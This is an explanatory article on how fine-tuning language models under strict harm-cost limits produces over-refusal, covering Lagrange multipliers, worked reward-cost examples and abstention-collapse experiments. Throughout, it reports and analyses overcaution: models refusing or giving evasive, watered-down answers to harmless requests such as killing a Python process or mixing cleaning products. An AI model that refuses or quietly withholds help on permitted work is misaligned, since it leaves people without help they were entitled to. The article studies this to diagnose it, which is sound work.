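# Over-refusal and the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness when language models are fine-tuned under strict cost limits

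## Fine-tuning a language model under a cost limit

Over-refusal is the tendency of a language model to decline harmless requests. It is usually a side effect of training the model to refuse harmful ones. One common way to do this is to train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping a learned harmfulness score, called the cost, at or below a set limit. When the limit is strict, the model tends to refuse too much, and researchers disagree about how much of this over-refusal is avoidable.

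A common example in discussions of over-refusal is the question of how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running Python program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes it in a collection of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, and pairs it with an unsafe question about killing a person. A model could give a full answer, with the command and perhaps a note about unsaved work. It could give a careful answer, with general remarks on how operating systems let people close programs but no command. Or it could refuse, saying that it doesn't help with killing.

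The full answer is clearly best here, but each of the three kinds of reply is useful in some cases. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose between similar options: a direct answer to a harmless request, high-level guidance where the details could do damage, and a refusal with alternatives where even partial help would be unsafe. Teaching the model to choose is the hard part, because reinforcement learning trains it through numerical scores.

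### Two scores from human comparisons

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text, trains it on examples of good responses, and then applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the model writes responses, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The second model is used because people can't rate every response in a long training run.

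That second model is the reward model. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, which in the work on cost limits means the more helpful one. The reward model learns to give each response a number, R, such that the gap between two numbers predicts which response people will pick. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, puts the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

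σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have the same reward score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding ten to every score would not change these predictions, because they depend only on the gap, so a reward of zero has no special meaning.

A limit on cost is meaningful only if cost has a zero or some other fixed point. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the constrained method that later work builds on in *Safe RLHF*, and they set the zero by collecting two kinds of label. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by harmlessness and also marked each response as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The cost model is trained on the rankings to give the more harmful response a higher cost, C, and on the safe/unsafe labels to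 give unsafe responses costs above zero and safe responses costs below it. The safe/unsafe labels add a term to the training loss that treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline response whose cost is exactly zero. Chittepu and colleagues leave that term out and train their cost model on comparisons alone, so their zero isn't tied in this way to anyone's judgement of what is safe.

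Using separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness means that annotators don't have to weigh one against the other. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed plan is the more helpful response and a refusal is the less harmful one, so an annotator who must give a single verdict has to decide which matters more. Asking about the two separately raised agreement between annotators modestly, from 62% on a single overall preference to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety. The bigger advantage is probably that the developer can decide how much weight to give harmlessness after the annotation is finished.

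Fine-tuning under a cost limit also uses a penalty from ordinary RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues note that response quality tends to fall when training only maximises a learned score. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability and grows as they diverge. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty, so a large β keeps the fine-tuned model close to the starting model.

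### The limit and the multiplier

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that for everything a model might write, so they settled for a limit on the average. Let x be a prompt, y a response, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model and d the cost limit. The problem, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states in nearly the same form, is then to

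maximise E[R(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d.

E is the average over prompts and the model's responses to them. A lower d is stricter. When d is zero, the average response must be at the border between safe and unsafe or on the safe side of it, but many individual responses can still be unsafe. Dai and colleagues set d to zero in their first round of training and to −3 in the next two (their own d has the opposite sign). Their conference slides, also titled *Safe RLHF* (2024), describe the −3 setting as a way to overshoot the constraint, which leaves a margin.

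Training algorithms handle a single score more easily than a score plus a limit, so the standard move is to turn the limit into a price. This gives the Lagrangian form of the problem:

minimise over λ ≥ 0, and maximise over π, the quantity E[R] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ·(E[C] − d).

The multiplier, λ, is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. While the average cost is above the limit, the bracket is positive, and the minimisation over λ increases λ. Once the average cost is below the limit, the bracket is negative and λ decreases, possibly to zero. In practice, the algorithm alternates between updating the language model at the current λ and adjusting λ based on the average cost of recent responses. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise explains that a cost above the limit gives the cost term more importance in the next update of the model.

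In Dai and colleagues' rule, ln λ changes at each step by α·λ·(average cost − limit), where α is a learning rate. In their third round, α was 0.04, λ started at 1 and the limit was −3. If the average cost at the first step is −1, it exceeds the limit by 2, so ln λ rises by 0.08 and λ goes from 1 to about 1.08. The penalty on harm increases even though an average cost of −1 is already on the safe side of zero. If the cost stays there, the increases compound. As written, the rule sets no maximum for λ, while *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier.

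Dai and colleagues' implementation treats the KL penalty differently from the formula above. In the formula, the KL penalty becomes relatively weaker as λ grows, because the cost term grows while β stays fixed. The implementation instead divides the combined score by 1 + λ and spreads the KL penalty over the reward and the cost so that its weight stays constant. Raising λ then shifts weight from reward to cost without weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A λ of 10 may therefore not have the same effect in two different implementations.

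The simplest alternative to all this has no limit. The developer picks a constant, ν, before training and maximises

R(x, y) − ν·C(x, y),

again with a KL penalty. With ν at 2, a response has to gain two points of reward to make up for each extra point of cost. This is the fixed-weight baseline. Dai and colleagues call it reward shaping, and they compared their method with seven values of ν between 0.01 and 100.

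For a fixed λ, the Lagrangian differs from the fixed-weight objective with ν = λ only by the term λ·d, which does not depend on the model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives a closed form for the best model at any fixed λ. That model multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by exp((R − λC)/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Constrained training adds a rule for finding λ and adjusting it during training. The dispute is mostly about whether this rule offers anything beyond convenience.

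*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a hybrid method that keeps a constant weight but applies it to a rectified penalty, max(E[C] − d, 0), which is zero while the model meets the limit and grows with the excess once it doesn't. Unlike the fixed-weight baseline, which rewards lower cost however safe the responses already are, this penalty gives no reward for reducing cost below the limit.

### Which refusals are mistakes

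A refusal is an over-refusal only if the request was harmless and the model should have answered it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to surface resemblance: a model that has learned to reject toxic prompts also rejects harmless ones that look like them, and stronger training against the toxic prompts can make this worse. Röttger and colleagues count a response as a full refusal even if it suggests an alternative, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it, but does nothing else.

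An evasive answer withholds or deflects what the user asked for without openly refusing, which makes it harder to spot than an open refusal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar category in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, implicit non-compliance, in which the reader has to infer that the model isn't going to do the task. The paper classifies responses by what they deliver, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or say they will comply and then don't. By that standard, the careful answer about the Python process is evasive, because it leaves out the command and doesn't tell the user that anything is missing.

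Language models gave evasive answers before cost limits were used in fine-tuning. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that an earlier Anthropic assistant could get stuck giving evasive responses for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question. They attribute this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. A cost model trained on such labels will pass on the preference for evasion, whatever algorithm uses it.

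A partial answer is sometimes the right one, though. Yuan and colleagues tested a question about the current and wiring needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, which could come from a fireworks technician or from someone who intends harm. GPT-5 openly declined to give the figures, pointed to the professional standards, and offered to draft a checklist for equipment suppliers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, also emphasises this openness. It objects to delivering "a watered-down version of the task without telling the user why", but it lets the model withhold its reasons for declining, provided the model is clear that it isn't helping.

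Other refusals are justified because help would do real harm, even if the user isn't malicious. Anthropic wants Claude to withhold serious assistance with biological weapons even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research, because the rare malicious user could do so much damage. The researcher loses out despite having a good reason to ask. Whether a refusal counts as justified or as an over-refusal therefore depends partly on policy, and two careful developers could classify the same reply differently.

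Training objectives also differ in how much they discourage refusals. Yuan and colleagues score each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiply the two scores. A curt refusal can therefore get almost no reward even if it is perfectly safe, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives gets some. Under a cost limit, a curt refusal lowers the average cost, and its only disadvantage is the reward it forgoes.

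### The frontier

Picture a graph with harmlessness on the horizontal axis and helpfulness on the vertical one, where each fine-tuned model is a dot. Take four models with invented scores out of 100:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 95 |
| D | 60 | 75 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates D. None of A, B and C dominates another, because in each pair one model scores higher on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. If no other attainable model dominates them either, they lie on the frontier, the set of attainable pairs of scores in which neither score can rise unless the other falls. On the graph, the frontier is a curve that slopes down from A at the upper left, through B, to C at the lower right. A new model with 80 for helpfulness and 90 for harmlessness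 would dominate B and move the curve outwards.

C and D might both refuse too many harmless requests, but for different reasons. C is on the frontier and needs its refusals to reach a harmlessness score of 95. If the developer wants fewer refusals, the remedy is a looser cost limit. D's refusals are unnecessary, since B is both more helpful and safer, and the remedy is better training.

Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness against helpfulness, using scores computed from crowdworkers' comparisons between models. At a given level of helpfulness, the models that learned harmlessness from AI feedback were less harmful than those that learned it from human labels. Claims about the frontier need this kind of evidence. However, the crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the harmlessness score partly measured evasiveness.

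It is hard to identify a trade-off from one model's results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The model may have traded some harmlessness for helpfulness, or it may have become slightly less harmless without becoming more helpful.

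Two questions remain. The first is why strict cost limits produce refusals when a careful answer might also have met the limit. The second is whether constrained training changes which combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness are achievable, or only which of them is chosen.

There are four views on what determines the attainable trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai and colleagues hold that adjusting the multiplier during training reaches combinations that constant weights miss. The opposing view is that a limit only selects a point on a frontier that a well-chosen constant weight ν would also reach. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) objects to limiting the average cost, because very safe responses can then offset unsafe ones, and argues for a limit on the cost of each response. The fourth view is that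 the cost model matters more than the algorithm, because if it assigns a high cost to harmless answers, any method that lowers cost will steer the language model away from them.

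## How strict limits and large multipliers lead to refusals

A refusal is usually the surest way to get a low cost score, because it contains almost nothing that a cost model could mark as harmful. A careful answer still contains some of what the user asked for, so its cost tends to be a little higher, even when annotators would call both replies safe. How often a fine-tuned model refuses therefore depends on how much reward it loses for each unit of cost it avoids by refusing, and on the multiplier, which sets how heavily training penalizes each unit of cost.

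### A worked example

Suppose a parent asks which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A full answer names the products, the gases they produce and how quickly the gases act. A careful answer lists the pairs to keep apart and explains what to do after an accident, but leaves out the chemistry. A refusal declines to discuss dangerous chemicals. The table gives each reply an invented reward and cost, and its score, R − λC, at three values of the multiplier λ.

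| Reply | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Careful answer | 3 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 7 |

The full answer scores 4 − λ, the careful answer 3 + λ, and the refusal −1 + 4λ. The full answer scores highest when λ is below 0.5, the careful answer when λ is between 0.5 and 4/3, and the refusal when λ is above 4/3.

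Because the penalty is linear, lowering the cost of an answer improves its score even when the answer is already safe. The careful answer has a cost of −1, which is on the safe side of zero, but moving to a refusal with a cost of −4 still adds 3λ to the score, as much as moving from 2 to −1 would. The refusal loses 4 points of reward, so it scores higher overall whenever λ is above 4/3. Dai and colleagues saw something like this with their fixed-weight baselines, where weights of 5, 10 and 100 increased harmlessness but reduced helpfulness.

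A cost limit sets the price indirectly. Leave the KL penalty aside for a moment and suppose that every prompt is like this one. The model can mix the three replies, and the best mix depends on the limit:

| Limit on average cost | Best mix of replies | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or higher | all full answers | 4 |
| 0 | half full, half careful | 3.5 |
| −1 | all careful | 3 |
| −2 | two-thirds careful, one-third refusals | 1.67 |
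| −3 | one-third careful, two-thirds refusals | 0.33 |
| −4 | all refusals | −1 |
| below −4 | no mix meets the limit | none |

Tightening the limit from 1 to −1 loses half a point of reward per unit. Beyond −1, careful answers can't lower the average cost any further, so some of them must be replaced with refusals, which loses 4/3 of a point per unit, the same 4/3 as before. This is the critical value of the multiplier for any limit between −1 and −4. Going over the limit gains more reward than it loses in penalty only when the multiplier is below 4/3.

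How strict a limit is depends on where it lies relative to the cost of a good careful answer and the cost of a refusal, so −3 is not a strict limit in general. Dai and colleagues used −3 in two rounds of training and their models still became more helpful, but their cost model has its own scale.

The rest of the training data also matters, because the limit applies to the average cost over all prompts. Suppose a fifth of the prompts are attacks that the model still answers at a cost of 6, and the rest are like the parent's question. To bring the overall average down to −1, the model needs an average of −2.75 on the harmless prompts, which means refusing 58% of them. The same limit caused no problem when all the prompts were benign, but the model now refuses most questions like the parent's to offset the cost of answering attacks.

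### What the KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty, the model shifts gradually between replies as λ changes, rather than jumping from one to another at a threshold. By the closed form given earlier, the best model at a fixed λ weights the starting model's replies by exp((R − λC)/β). Suppose the starting model gives the three replies equally often and β is 1. At λ = 1 the weights are e³ for the full answer, e⁴ for the careful answer and e³ for the refusal, so the model refuses 21% of the time. At λ = 2 the weights are e², e⁵ and e⁷, and it refuses 88% of the time.

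Refusals now appear under limits that didn't require any before. Meeting the limit of −1 requires a λ of about 0.92, which gives 25% full answers, 58% careful ones and 17% refusals. The KL penalty keeps some full answers, each with a cost of 1, and the refusals bring the average cost down to the limit. An all-careful model would meet the same limit with a higher average reward, but it would be further from the starting model.

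The smaller β is, the more abruptly refusals rise with λ. At β = 0.1, they go from 2% at λ = 1.2 to 88% at λ = 1.4, so a developer who tunes λ by hand could easily miss the range where the model gives mostly careful answers. The result also depends heavily on how often the starting model refuses. If it refused only 1% of the time and split the rest evenly between full and careful answers, then at λ = 2 and β = 1 the fine-tuned model would refuse 12% of the time instead of 88%.

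### When the multiplier keeps rising

So far λ has stood still. In constrained training it moves, and if the model can't meet the limit, nothing stops it from rising.

If the limit in the example is −5, even a model that refuses every time exceeds it by 1, because its average cost is −4. Under Dai and colleagues' rule, ln λ then rises by at least α·λ at every step. With their third-round settings, α = 0.04 and a starting λ of 1, an excess of exactly 1 takes λ past 4/3 at the seventh step, past 30 at the 26th, and to around 200,000 two steps later. The growth is faster than exponential because each increase in ln λ is proportional to λ. A real run would reach these values sooner, since the model would begin with some full and careful answers and a larger excess.

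Dai and colleagues' implementation divides by 1 + λ, which keeps the updates a reasonable size and prevents a multiplier that large from wrecking the training run. But the division leaves reward with only 9% of the weight at λ = 10 and about 3% at λ = 30. Training continues smoothly while the objective becomes almost entirely cost minimisation, which is harder to notice than a failed run.

The constant weight on the KL penalty, β/2 in this implementation, reduces refusals somewhat. If that weight is 1, the model in the example refuses 59% of the time at λ = 2, compared with 88% under the textbook formula. As λ grows without bound, refusals level off at 95% instead of approaching 100%. At that limit the model still refuses nearly everything, and the starting model and the cost scores determine which refusals it avoids, with no influence from helpfulness.

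A developer could check for this problem before training by scoring a stock refusal on every training prompt. If the average cost of those refusals is above the limit, the limit is probably out of reach. A limit only slightly above that average is reachable in principle but nearly as bad. In the example, a limit of −3.9 requires the model to refuse 97% of the time.

Reachable limits can also cause trouble because λ responds late. Dai and colleagues estimate the average cost from a moving average of recent cost scores. When the model's responses improve quickly, the moving average still includes older, more harmful ones, so λ keeps rising for a while after the current responses have met the limit. When λ is high, the rule corrects it fairly quickly. At λ = 10, with costs half a unit below the limit and α at 0.04, ln λ falls by 0.2 in one step, lowering λ to about 8.2. The overshoot in λ may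 therefore be brief, but a greater concern is that the model may not recover from what it learned in the meantime.

This point calls for some caution because Dai and colleagues changed several settings at once. In the first of their three rounds, the limit was 0 and α was only 0.01. In the second, they tightened the limit to −3 and raised α to 0.04, but lowered the starting value of λ from 1 to 0.5. They don't report separate runs that would show how much each change mattered.

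### A fixed penalty with a threshold

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* prevents the multiplier from growing without bound because its method, CS-RLHF, applies a constant λ to the rectified penalty. If the limit cannot be met, the penalty always stays active, and the method becomes the fixed-weight baseline with ν equal to λ.

The CS-RLHF paper's table of training settings gives the cost limit as "−0.4, −0.5". If the minus signs are taken literally, no response could meet this limit, because the cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The most likely explanation is a difference in sign convention. Dai and colleagues write their limit with the opposite sign, so under their convention these values would mean 0.4 and 0.5. That fits the rest of the CS-RLHF paper, which treats 0.5 as the border of the safe region.

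The paper's main theoretical claim is a theorem about how large λ has to be. It assumes that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. According to the theorem, if λ is at least R_max/ε, the best model under the penalised objective exceeds the limit by at most ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best model that meets the limit.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model with the highest penalised score exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its reward is at most R_max and its penalty is more than λε, which is at least R_max, so its penalised score is below zero. A model that meets the limit has no penalty, and the proof assumes that the best such model scores at least zero. The model that exceeds the limit would then score lower, so it couldn't have had the highest score.

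The argument wrongly assumes that the best model within the limit has a reward of at least zero, when the bound on rewards allows anything down to −R_max. Suppose the limit is 0 and there are only two possible replies, one with reward 4 and cost 1 and the other with reward −4 and cost 0. R_max is 4, so for ε = 0.8 the theorem requires a λ of 5. The first reply then scores 4 − 5 = −1 and the second scores −4. The model with the highest score always gives the first reply, which exceeds the limit by 1, more than the 0.8 allowed.

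Replacing R_max with 2R_max fixes the proof, because two rewards bounded by R_max in size can differ by up to 2R_max. Only the range of rewards can matter, since the zero of a reward model is arbitrary. The correction is minor for the theory, which still holds with λ at least 2R_max/ε, but it doubles the penalty for a developer who uses the formula.

The paper doesn't use the formula in practice. It notes that the algorithm needs no information about R_max, and it sets λ by trial, using 20 for the main training run. An ablation compares a λ that varied between 3 and 10 with a λ fixed at 30. With the smaller values, nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) moved into the safe region, but many stayed outside it. With λ at 30, all responses to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts were in the safe region, but many also moved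 into the low-reward region. The paper describes a significant drop in overall helpfulness, including for replies that were safe and potentially useful.

This is direct evidence that a large penalty can suppress good answers, but the two conditions differ in whether λ varies as well as in its size. The results are scatter plots of learned reward and cost scores and don't count refusals, so some of the loss could come from evasive or poor answers rather than refusals.

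### Why a larger penalty should not matter, and does

The ablation is surprising because, in theory, raising λ from 10 to 30 should make no difference if both are above the critical value. In the worked example with a limit of −2, where the best mix has one-third refusals, the critical value is 4/3. At λ = 2, exceeding the limit by one unit gains 4/3 of a point of reward but adds a penalty of 2, which is a net loss. At λ = 30, the penalty is 30, which is still a net loss. In either case, going below the limit loses reward and gains nothing. The best model is therefore the same for every λ above 4/3.

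The problem is probably that CS-RLHF never measures the true average cost, only the mean cost of each small batch of responses. If that mean is above the limit, the cost term enters the update with its full weight λ, and otherwise it is left out. A model whose true average is right at the limit will have batches above it about half the time by chance, and each of those batches pushes the model towards lower cost.

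A rough calculation, which is not in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, shows how much this could matter. Training settles when the average effect of the cost term balances that of the reward, which requires the average multiplier to equal the critical value. If the critical value is 4/3 and λ is 30 whenever the penalty is on, the penalty has to be on in (4/3)/30 of batches, or about 4%. If batch means are roughly normally distributed, the true mean has to be about 1.7 standard deviations of the batch mean below the limit for only 4% of batches to exceed it.

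So the model keeps a safety margin that the limit doesn't require, and this margin grows with λ and shrinks as batches get larger. In the example with a limit of −2, the margin raises refusals from a third to about 44% with batches of 64 responses, and to roughly three-quarters with batches of four, the per-device size in the paper's settings. The calculation assumes that the push is equally strong in every batch where the penalty is on. But batches that go over the limit contain more high-cost responses than usual, which probably strengthens the push and widens the margin further.

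The estimate depends heavily on the critical value, which the paper doesn't report. CS-RLHF's costs lie between 0 and 1, so one unit of cost corresponds to far more reward than in the worked example. Passing the example's costs through the same squashing function gives 0.73, 0.27 and 0.02, and raises the penalty per unit of cost at which refusals overtake careful answers from 4/3 to about 16. With a critical value of 16 and a λ of 30, the penalty would apply in about half of the batches and the model would be almost exactly at the limit, so batch noise would explain very little.

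Another possible explanation is that the limit could not be met, as the printed settings imply, so the penalty always applied. A weight between 3 and 10 would then favour careful answers and a weight of 30 would favour refusals, much as in the ablation. Repeating the λ = 30 run with a much larger batch would help to separate the two explanations, because a larger batch would remove the noise but would not make the limit achievable.

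A multiplier's effect depends on the units of reward and cost, so a λ of 30 on one team's scale may be a weaker penalty than a λ of 5 on another's.

### Why refusals can persist

The discussion above covers where training ends up if it has time to settle. Separate research, on wrong answers rather than harmful ones, looks at what happens during training. It suggests that once a model has been pushed into refusing, the change may be hard to reverse.

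The scoring rule here gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining (declining to answer) and −w for a wrong answer. To get the highest average score, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). With w = 4 that threshold is 80%, and answering a question that the model gets right half the time scores −1.5 points on average. The rule looks well suited to reducing confident errors, since it doesn't discourage the model from answering questions it knows.

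Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, proved that training on this rule can lead to a model that answers almost nothing. Let p be the probability that the model answers, and write it as p = σ(v), where v is the number that training adjusts. Two forces act on v:

- the score's pull, which is p(1 − p) times the average gain from answering;
- the KL penalty's pull, which is p(1 − p) times β times the distance of v from its starting value.

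The gradients of the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. As the model approaches total abstention, the reward gradient that might push it to answer the easy questions shrinks towards zero. So does the KL penalty's pull towards the starting model, which would be most useful at that point.

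How strongly the KL penalty discourages abstention depends on the direction of the divergence. RLHF normally averages over what the model in training writes, which gives total abstention a finite penalty. If the average is instead taken over what the starting model would have written, the penalty grows without limit as the answer rate approaches zero. Che and colleagues show that this version would keep the answer rate from falling below a level roughly proportional to β.

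The collapse needs three conditions. Answering everything has to lose points on average over the training questions, because otherwise nothing pushes the model to abstain. Abstaining has to be a discrete action that the model takes instead of answering. And the decision has to depend on a mechanism that all questions share and that has a limited range. If each question had its own adjustable v, training would push the hard questions towards abstaining and leave the easy ones alone, apart from a few borderline cases. With a shared mechanism, the penalty on hard questions also lowers the answer rate on easy ones.

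On the training curve, a model that is learning to refuse can look like one that is steadily improving. Its average reward is negative at first because it answers questions it gets wrong. As it abstains more, the average rises towards zero, and the remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, using short factual questions. They restricted the first token of each response to either answer or refuse, and mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points. They then tracked 500 held-out questions of the kind the model answers accurately.

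In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each with a different random seed, the median probability of answering these easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. The model hadn't lost the ability to answer them, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero and the KL gradient was below 0.0000000002, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

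The 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it later recovered. Its answer probability stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then rose to a median of 1.0 between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The mean reached only 0.65, so the model still abstained on a good share of the easy questions. The theory allows for late recoveries because the pull towards answering becomes extremely weak but doesn't quite disappear. However, this was a single run, and a developer who planned to train for only a few thousand steps would have stopped before the recovery.

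Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models with the same kind of scoring rule and got mostly good results, so the collapse does not always occur. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, with error penalties from 0 to 20. At penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the model learned to abstain on most of the hard puzzles and few of the easy ones. At 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300. At 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

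These results roughly fit the condition that answering everything must lose points. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong. At that accuracy, answering everything would gain slightly with a penalty of 5 and lose about 0.8 points per puzzle with a penalty of 10. The fit is only rough because the model was less accurate early in training and the researchers also penalised badly formatted responses in proportion to the error penalty. Large penalties don't always end in collapse. On competition mathematics problems, where Mohamadi and colleagues used a larger model, a penalty of 10 raised abstention to only 34%.

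The mathematics of fading gradients carries over from wrong answers and abstentions to harmful answers and refusals, though the whole account may not. A short overshoot in λ could therefore affect the model long after λ has fallen. Suppose a high λ has left the model in the worked example refusing 99.9% of the time and giving careful answers the rest of the time. Now λ falls back to 1, where the careful answer scores 4 and the refusal 3. The expected gradient towards the careful answer is its probability times its advantage over the average, or about 0.001. With an even split between the two replies, it would be 0.25, or 250 times as strong. A batch of 64 responses to such prompts would contain a careful answer only about 6% of the time, so most updates would have no careful answer to reinforce.

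But extending these results from wrong answers to harmful ones is still an analogy. Che and colleagues scored answers that a program can check, while a cost model's scores are learned and can be wrong. Their penalty was also constant, whereas an adjustable multiplier falls once the average cost is under the limit, which removes the pressure that started the collapse. But abstaining received no reward in their experiments, while a refusal under a linear cost penalty receives 4λ in the worked example, so the incentive to refuse could well be stronger than in their experiments.

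The biggest difference between the experiments and ordinary assistants is probably the form of the refusal. In the experiments, a single token decided whether the model would answer. An ordinary assistant can give a careful answer that falls between full help and none, such as one that begins with a warning and then helps, or one that begins helpfully and ends in generalities. Che and colleagues list free-form refusals among the cases they haven't tested, and both of their models come from one family.

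## The view that an adjustable multiplier reaches a better frontier

In the worked example, a multiplier of 1 led to mostly careful answers and a multiplier of 2 to mostly refusals. A developer who fixes the multiplier before training has to guess where the model will switch from one to the other. Dai and colleagues think a fixed multiplier will usually be too low or too high, because it applies the same pressure however harmful or harmless the model has become. An adjustable multiplier falls once the model meets the limit, which leaves room for helpfulness to improve.

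Dai and colleagues report that their constrained model lay beyond the helpfulness-harmlessness curve formed by their models trained with constant weights. If the adjustable multiplier was the reason, some over-refusal comes from using constant weights, and a developer could eliminate that portion without accepting more harm.

### Three rounds of fine-tuning

In their 2023 experiments, Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that was weak even then. It was their reproduction of a Stanford model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. They chose it partly because it gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts, so there was plenty to correct.

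They then ran three rounds of constrained training, with cost limits of 0, −3 and −3. In each round they collected three to six responses per prompt, gathered new labels for helpfulness and harm, and trained new reward and cost models before fine-tuning the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the successful prompts to the training set. The three rounds produced Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

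Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Beaver-v3 also had higher Elo ratings, which turn the results of pairwise comparisons into one number per model. With human judges, it gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 364-point lead wins about 89% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 points for helpfulness and 268 for harmlessness.

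So constrained training can improve both measures at once, at least when the starting model is weak. But we can't tell from these results how much the multiplier contributed, because the prompts, labels, reward model and cost model all changed from round to round, and there was no three-round run with a constant weight to compare against.

These results also show little about over-refusal. The evaluation prompts came from questions written for the 14 harm categories, from public datasets and from the researchers' own attacks, and Dai and colleagues didn't count refusals of benign requests separately. One of their examples suggests that such a count would have been useful. When asked to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some, including less crowded classrooms, while Beaver-v3 declined and argued for open access. The paper presents the first reply as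 a successful attack and the second as the improvement, but a student preparing for a debate could easily ask that question, and many developers would call the second reply an over-refusal.

### Seven constant weights

The evidence for a better frontier comes from a separate comparison, in which Dai and colleagues trained baselines with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Weights of 5, 10 and 100 reduced helpfulness, while weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness too much. The models trained with weights of 1 and 2 struck a better balance but still improved less than the constrained model.

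This comparison sets one constrained run, from the first round with a limit of 0, against a curve. Showing that constrained training has a better frontier would require constrained runs at several limits and a second curve drawn through them. It would also require repeated runs, since fine-tuning the same model twice with different random seeds can give noticeably different results. The paper reports no repeated runs for this comparison.

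The grid of weights is also coarse. Only two of the seven fall in the useful range, and none lies between ν = 2 and ν = 5, where cost's share of the total weight rises from two-thirds to five-sixths. A weight of 1.5 or 3 might have done better than any of the seven. A very large improvement would be surprising, but a modest one would be enough to defeat the paper's case.

The constant-weight runs may also have had a weaker KL penalty relative to the score. The constrained runs use the 1 + λ scaling described earlier, but the paper does not describe any scaling for the constant weights. If those runs simply replaced the reward in ordinary RLHF with R − νC, as the formula suggests, the constrained version's relative penalty would be about 1.5 times as strong at a weight of 2 and about 50 times as strong at 100. Some of the damage at high constant weights could then come from the model drifting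 too far from its starting point.

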